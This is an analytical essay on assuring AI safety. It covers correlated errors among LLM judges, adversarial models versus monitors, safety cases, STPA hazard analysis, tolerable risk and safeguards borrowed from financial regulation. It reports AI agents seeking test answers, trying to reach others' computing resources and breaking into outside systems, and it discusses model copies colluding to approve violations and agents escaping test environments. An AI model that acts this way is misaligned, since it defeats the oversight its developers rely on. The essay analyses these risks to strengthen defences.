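Joint failures were common enough in these experiments to count. Butler and Finelli showed that they cannot be counted in the systems where independence matters most. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate of joint failure is instead one in 100,000 hours, a year-long test would still probably contain none, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would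 think the system over 300 times safer than it is.

Measuring each version more carefully doesn't avoid the problem, because the system's failure rate also depends on how often versions fail together. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails on one input in a million and handles one input a second. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Measuring joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system. A voting system fails at least as often as any given pair of its versions fail together, so the pair's joint failure rate has to be as low as the target for the whole system.

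Engineers have a stronger case for assuming independent failures in hardware that wears out than in software. They can put duplicate components in separate cases with separate power supplies and shield them from interference, which gives them a physical reason to expect the components to fail independently. No similar barrier keeps two programmers from making the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that using diverse versions of a program almost certainly makes a system more reliable, but by an amount that is very difficult to state, so diversity probably increases safety more than it increases justified confidence in that safety.

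### How often language models make the same mistakes

AI developers increasingly use one language model to check another. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

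Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They suggest that as models' mistakes become harder for people to find, the models people rely on to find them will increasingly make the same mistakes.

A standard formula expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ (zero if their errors are unrelated, one if they always err together), then:

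Independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above 2.6.

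How often all the judges are wrong on the same item matters more for safety. Each of Kohli's judges was wrong on about a third of the items, so nine independent judges would all be wrong about once in 24,000 items. Kohli's nine were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. They therefore shared about 16% of a typical judge's errors, more than the tenth assumed in the example of the three safeguards. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

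Results on other tasks are similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by older models from three companies.

| Study | Answers combined | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent answers |
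|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last value in the table comes from applying the formula to the reported correlation. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters will all err in the same direction when something surprising happens, but among human forecasters the correlation is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

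The three models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 91% to 93% of the time. At that accuracy, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. A second model checking the first would therefore catch only about 40% of its mistakes on this task, compared with about 92% if their errors were independent.

Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, good judges will all appear to fail on those items. Three judges who each made independent mistakes 5% of the time would then show a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key hardly affected their results for weaker judges, but weaker judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few errors in the key make little difference. The true correlation among the best models could be well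 below 0.56 and still be far from zero.

Developers can reduce the overlap in errors by using different kinds of checker. The strongest models' errors were almost uncorrelated (0.07) with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models.

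Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify models that fail separately. They measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers when it processed them together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Among 38 models, even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but this excess agreement was about half as large as for the most similar pairs. Using models with different designs doesn't always prevent shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised kind of judging model.

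### Opponents

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, which nobody places deliberately, whereas an opponent looks for the cases that every safeguard misses. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the security researchers Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, compares ordinary reliability work to programming Murphy's computer, on which anything that can go wrong eventually will. It says that designing a secure network protocol is more like programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

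The three safeguards with a shared weakness let through one random case in 1,000. An opponent that can keep trying new approaches, each with that chance of success, will probably get through within a few thousand attempts. One that knows how the safeguards work can start with the shared weakness and may succeed at once. Even if the safeguards fail independently and miss only one random case in a million, an opponent with private copies of all three can practise on them until something works. A miss rate measured on random cases is therefore a poor guide to how the safeguards will do against an opponent, unless the safeguards also limit how many times it can try and what it can learn from each attempt.

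MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a related distinction in his 2017 essay *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and adds a defence against each, while someone with a security mindset tries to reduce the number of assumptions on which the system's safety depends. For example, a company could encrypt its customers' passwords and guard the key closely, or it could store only a scrambled form from which nobody can directly recover them. The second design has no key to steal, so in terms of the earlier arithmetic, it removes a shared cause instead of adding a layer. The security mindset is hard to apply to a trained model because nobody yet has a short list of assumptions from which its safety would follow.

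Many AI failures don't involve an opponent. A model that misreads an invoice has no reason to get the error past an auditor, so error rates and independent checks work for it much as they do for other software. It makes sense to count an AI system as an opponent of a particular safeguard if getting past the safeguard would help it with its task or earn it a reward in training, and if it can learn something about how the safeguard works and change its behaviour accordingly. It doesn't need malice or a lasting plan. The same model can be an opponent of a network restriction that blocks its task but not of a spelling checker. OpenAI's agents met this description in July 2026 while looking for test answers.

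Even if a model is harmless, its user can also be an opponent, as when a criminal rewords a request until the model complies. Training a model to satisfy a monitor can have the same effect as an opponent searching for a way past the monitor.

Treating a harmless system as an opponent wastes money and may block useful work, but the measured miss rate is almost meaningless if an opponent is mistaken for a harmless system. When the harm would be irreversible, it is reasonable to treat the system as an opponent until there is good evidence that it isn't one.

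### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Optimists can reply that AI is unusually well suited to redundancy. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating them and taking majority votes. Developers can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for and have them check one another. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote among nine copies is wrong about once in 1,100 decisions, and a vote among 21 is wrong about once in 740,000.

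This works only if the copies fail independently. If a misconception misleads every copy in 1% of cases, the majority will be wrong at least 1% of the time, even with a million copies. In the study of numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Asking again mostly removes random slips, and the mistakes that remain are built into the model.

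Requiring unanimity can work better than voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a system that stopped whenever any model disagreed would have let through a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions, though it would also have stopped on many that the majority got right. Some older safety systems also require agreement. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals near Gothenburg that turned red if two separately written programs disagreed. Stopping may be less safe for an AI system in the middle of a task than for a train.

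Copies of a model are less reliable as checks on each other when they are working against a safeguard. They have the same training, so if one has a reason to get round a rule, the others probably do too. A copy that should report a violation may approve it instead, as happened during the Hugging Face break-in. In that case, at least one checker must have no stake in the result, and the others must be unable to persuade or deceive it. A power switch on a separate circuit meets that requirement more easily than another copy of the model, if the person in charge of the switch knows when to use it.

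## What AI developers can borrow from critical systems and from financial regulation

Even if the record of ordinary software is weak evidence about advanced AI, AI developers may be able to use methods from critical systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants, where one failure can kill many people. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that putting more effort into everyday methods does not produce the reliability that critical systems require. Engineers need different methods to build these systems and to justify trusting them.

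By the rule of three, a team would need three billion tests without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion uses, so more testing is not enough. Engineers can instead add a separate device that protects against the program's failures. If the program controls the heating in a chemical plant, the device can cut the power above a set temperature. The device is simple enough to analyse completely, so engineers need much weaker evidence about the program. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a device a guard, and recommend one where checking a result is easier than producing it. They compared most of the AI safety frameworks they had read to a fox guarding a henhouse, because those frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself.

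Engineers verify flight software mainly by reviewing and testing code, as any web company does. Unlike a web company, they also analyze hazards and argue that the evidence applies to the particular system in its setting. Boeing's case for the 737 MAX lacked that argument. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing told regulators that the new flight-control function had performed well in a military tanker and that this was enough evidence. The function differed in key ways on the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not tell the pilots about those differences.

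### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence. For an AI system, one small claim might be that a monitor will raise an alert if an agent working inside the company does something seriously harmful without permission.

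OpenAI has published a result that could support this claim, though not as part of a safety case. The company took a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved and replayed them with a new monitoring system. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be low-severity.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the useful claim people draw from it. Here the measurement covers a few past incidents, but the useful claim is about future ones. Connecting the two requires an argument that the replayed incidents are typical of what the agent might do.

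A doubt that would break the argument is called a defeater. An obvious one here is that OpenAI could replay only the incidents that somebody had already noticed. Suppose agents took 100 seriously harmful actions and staff noticed 50. The new monitor might catch all 50 of those in the replay but only 20 of the other 50. It would then score 100% in the test while catching only 70% of all the harmful actions.

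The authors could answer this defeater by having colleagues plant misbehaviour designed to be hard to see, or by narrowing the claim to known kinds of misbehaviour. The word "seriously" is also open to doubt, because one of the misses that OpenAI classed as minor was a model's failed attempt to access other employees' computing resources.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every defeater refuted or openly accepted as a remaining risk before a case is finished. They also want the whole argument to be strong enough that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion. The claim about the monitor can't meet that standard today, because a more capable model might misbehave in a way that no past incident resembles. Building the case is still worthwhile, because it shows exactly which assumption the claim depends on.

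### Safety cases for frontier AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers argue for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries but leave out much of what made them succeed there. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins et al. reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test.

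Feakins and colleagues also found faults in the arguments themselves. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes its safety case to confirm a decision it has already made.

The criticism is fair, but the remedy is harder for AI than for aircraft. A decision about a turbine blade's thickness counts as evidence because engineers know how thickness affects failure. AI developers know much less about how a choice of training data affects what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. They can record every careful decision and still be unable to show that the decisions worked, which is partly why they rely on testing the finished model.

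OpenAI has since accepted part of the criticism. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Developers would therefore have to argue for safety during training instead of waiting until release. However, the proposal requires documentation, not a full safety case, which OpenAI treats as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

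Under OpenAI's proposal, as the journalist 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in a training run's safety case, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that undermines the case. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

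The dissenting report is a good idea because it gives somebody the job of finding defeaters. But the author, the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for a company that wants the run to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposals would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

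### Analysing the whole system

A safety case can only address the hazards its developers have identified. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, can find hazards that arise even when no part is broken. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, then map who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. For each control action, they ask whether harm could result if the action is missing, wrong, or badly timed, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out why each harmful case might happen.

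*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imaginary AI company whose research agent might try to send secret code outside the company. In one of the control actions, the safety team shuts the agent down. The team might fail to do this, do it when nothing is wrong, do it too late, or keep the agent off longer than necessary.

Mylius examines what could cause the late shutdown. In his scenario, the team detects the agent trying to send out code but lets it continue because the company wants an important piece of research finished. The causes he lists are that the company's goals conflict, the team believes closer monitoring will be enough, nobody on the team has the authority to overrule the head of research, and managers underestimate how much damage the leak would do. The agent then gets the code out. The monitor and the off switch both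 work, so testing either one would not have revealed the problem.

Something close to this scenario happened in 2026. OpenAI's staff saw a warning in June and let the test continue, though they seem to have misunderstood the warning rather than given in to commercial pressure. OpenAI's new guidelines address the missing authority with vetoes. They also address one kind of delay by calling for training to pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

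The evidence that STPA works is encouraging but limited. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement relies on hindsight, and the pilot concerned the reliability of online services. STPA also identifies ways a system can fail but not how probable they are, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough.

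### Tolerable and residual risk

Residual risk is what remains after all the safeguards are in place. Tolerable risk is the amount that the people responsible, or society, will put up with. MIRI's essay by a former refinery engineer gives some comparisons:

| Risk | Probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts | About 1 in 10,000 a year | One death |
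| NASA's limit for crewed spaceflight | 1 in 270 per mission | Death of the crew |
| Arthur Compton's limit for igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million | Death of everyone |
| Extinction from AI, according to a 2023 survey of experts | 5% or 10% | Death of everyone |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since one is an annual rate, one is per mission, and the survey figure covers the whole field of AI. Astronauts also know the danger and accept it, while most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have had no say. Even Compton's limit of 3 in a million comes to 24,000 expected deaths when all 8 billion people alive are at risk.

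The extinction estimate rests on opinion, because there are no past superintelligent machines to count. The median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording, which makes the survey a poor measurement of the risk. But even 5% is nearly 17,000 times Compton's limit, so the experts would have to be overestimating the risk by at least that factor for it to be tolerable by his standard.

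The engineer, who thinks extinction is much more likely than the survey suggests, also makes a rough guess at the residual risk. An international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research might cut it by another factor of 10. Together, these would at best reduce the survey's 5% to 50 in a million, still about 17 times Compton's limit. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of its own residual risk.

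British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle, but note that an existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity. If so, no cost would be disproportionate. The benefit is finite if only people now alive are counted. For example, if a society will pay £2 million to prevent one death, a safeguard that cuts the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in a billion is worth £16 million, because it saves eight lives in expectation. A safeguard that cuts the chance by one in a million is worth £16 billion.

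Nobody can tell which of those two safeguards a developer has built. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why the usual reliability calculation doesn't work for AI. Suppose a furnace malfunctions once in ten years, and its owner will tolerate a fire once in 10,000 years. The emergency valve may then fail in at most one of every 1,000 malfunctions, and engineers choose their methods to meet that target. Developers of an AI model don't know how often the dangerous situation will arise or how often the safeguard will fail when it does. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and the model can fail in ways nobody has seen before.

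Researchers have since become better at estimating failure rates, but mostly for failures that somebody has already thought of. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, which reduced the risk of scheming (secretly pursuing aims that the developer would reject) from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could record what remains as residual risk and accept it. But the developer would need a separate argument to get from a rate in tests to the probability of a catastrophe.

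Khlaaf proposes assessing a system only for stated conditions of use. A regulator can approve a self-driving car for motorways in clear weather without deciding whether it is safe in a city in the snow. This would work well for an AI system that answers questions about a bank's mortgages. It works less well for advanced AI, because customers want a system that can do almost anything, and an agent that escapes its test environment has also left the conditions it was assessed for.

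### Trading limits and kill switches

Financial regulators have written rules for software they don't fully understand, run by firms in a hurry, so their rules may suit AI companies better than aircraft makers' methods do. American brokers must check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. European firms that trade by algorithm must also have a kill switch that cancels all their unfilled orders at once.

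These rules help only if firms connect the controls properly. Knight Capital's loss came after the American rule took effect. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The controls and the cancellation together stopped over 99% of the mistaken order, but British regulators fined the bank nearly £62 million, partly because it had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order.

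A trading limit works only if dangerous actions are large in some way that a simple program can measure. Developers could copy such limits almost unchanged for many things an AI agent might do, such as spending money, deleting files or renting computers. But these limits wouldn't stop a short message that persuades an employee to reveal a password.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a trading limit acts later than a trading limit does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors inspect a model's activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a harmful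 action could continue for an hour. A limit that blocks the action until somebody approves it would be slower for the user but much safer.

### Trading halts

After the Flash Crash, American regulators tightened the rules for halting the whole stock market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again if it falls 13%, and it ends for the day if the fall reaches 20%. Halts are based on the assumptions that everyone stops together, waiting does little harm, and people will use the time to find out what is going on.

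The evidence on trading halts is mixed. The five-second halt in 2010 came just before prices recovered. American markets halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and reopened in an orderly way each time, though nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7% in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. Once prices had fallen by 5%, traders seem to have rushed to sell before the second halt could stop them, so the halts probably sped up the fall.

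OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 resembled a halt in that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them with attacks. But OpenAI paused alone, and a company that does so may lose ground to its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep the pause short. A compulsory halt for the whole industry would remove that reason but could recreate China's problem, because companies that expected regulators to stop training once models reached a certain level of ability might rush to finish their largest runs first.

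A common halt would also need an agreed trigger. Stock markets can base theirs on share prices, which update every second, but AI companies each use their own tests and thresholds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could at least define a shared measure.

### Independent validation

American bank regulators' 2011 guidance on models asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who did not build the model and who have enough knowledge and influence to get it changed. This assumes that reviewers can see how the model works and can eventually check its predictions against what happened. For example, a bank that uses a 99% value-at-risk model can count the days on which losses exceed the limit, and ten such days in a year instead of the expected two or three would mean that something is wrong.

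Validation can fail even when both assumptions hold. In January 2012, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new value-at-risk model that roughly halved the measured risk of a trading portfolio. The portfolio lost over $6 billion that year, and the bank later found errors in the spreadsheets behind the model. The reviewers were formally independent of the people who built the model, but they worked for the same bank and were under pressure to finish.

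Outside assessors of AI have more independence than JPMorgan's reviewers, but less access. Anthropic has promised METR staff access similar to its employees', but not to its model designs, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR said that in an earlier trial at OpenAI, the company redacted some of the findings METR could share. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outside researcher about model designs. It says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, but they dispute its account. Whichever account is right, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

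In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

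These terms could expose a false claim in a safety case. But a bank regulator can order a bank to stop using a model, and Apollo has no such authority over OpenAI. A bank can also use a year of trading results to correct a value-at-risk model, whereas developers can't rely on waiting for results to correct a wrong judgment about catastrophic risk.

### Resilience and incident reporting

The newest financial rules are based on the assumption that systems will fail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test how well they withstand computer failures and attacks, and to manage their dependence on outside suppliers. It also lets regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly. British rules require firms to identify the services that matter most to the public and set limits on how much disruption to each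 is tolerable. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible conditions.

It is too early to say how well this works. The CrowdStrike outage gave some evidence that preparation helps, but the Treasury Committee's count of bank outages ends in February 2025, a month before the deadline, and nobody has published a comparable count for the period since.

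Resilience rules carry over best to organisations that use AI systems or are exposed to them. A hospital can decide how long it could manage without its AI supplier and practise doing so, and a bank can prepare for attacks by other people's AI agents. However, the rules assume that somebody can restore the service afterwards, so setting a tolerable period of disruption doesn't help with harm that can't be undone.

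DORA also requires a firm to notify its regulator within four hours of classing an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it. The regulator can then warn other firms and may see a pattern that none of them could see alone. AI companies would benefit from a similar rule, since agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems within a few months of each other. OpenAI promises in its guidelines to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish findings after an investigation, but a company can take a long time to investigate itself.

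A reporting duty might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody with the power to act recognised the agents' message board as a serious incident when staff first saw it. The duty would have to cover surprising behaviour that has not yet done harm, just as aviation's reporting systems cover near misses. Companies would then file many reports that turned out not to matter, and the regulator would need staff who could identify the few important ones.
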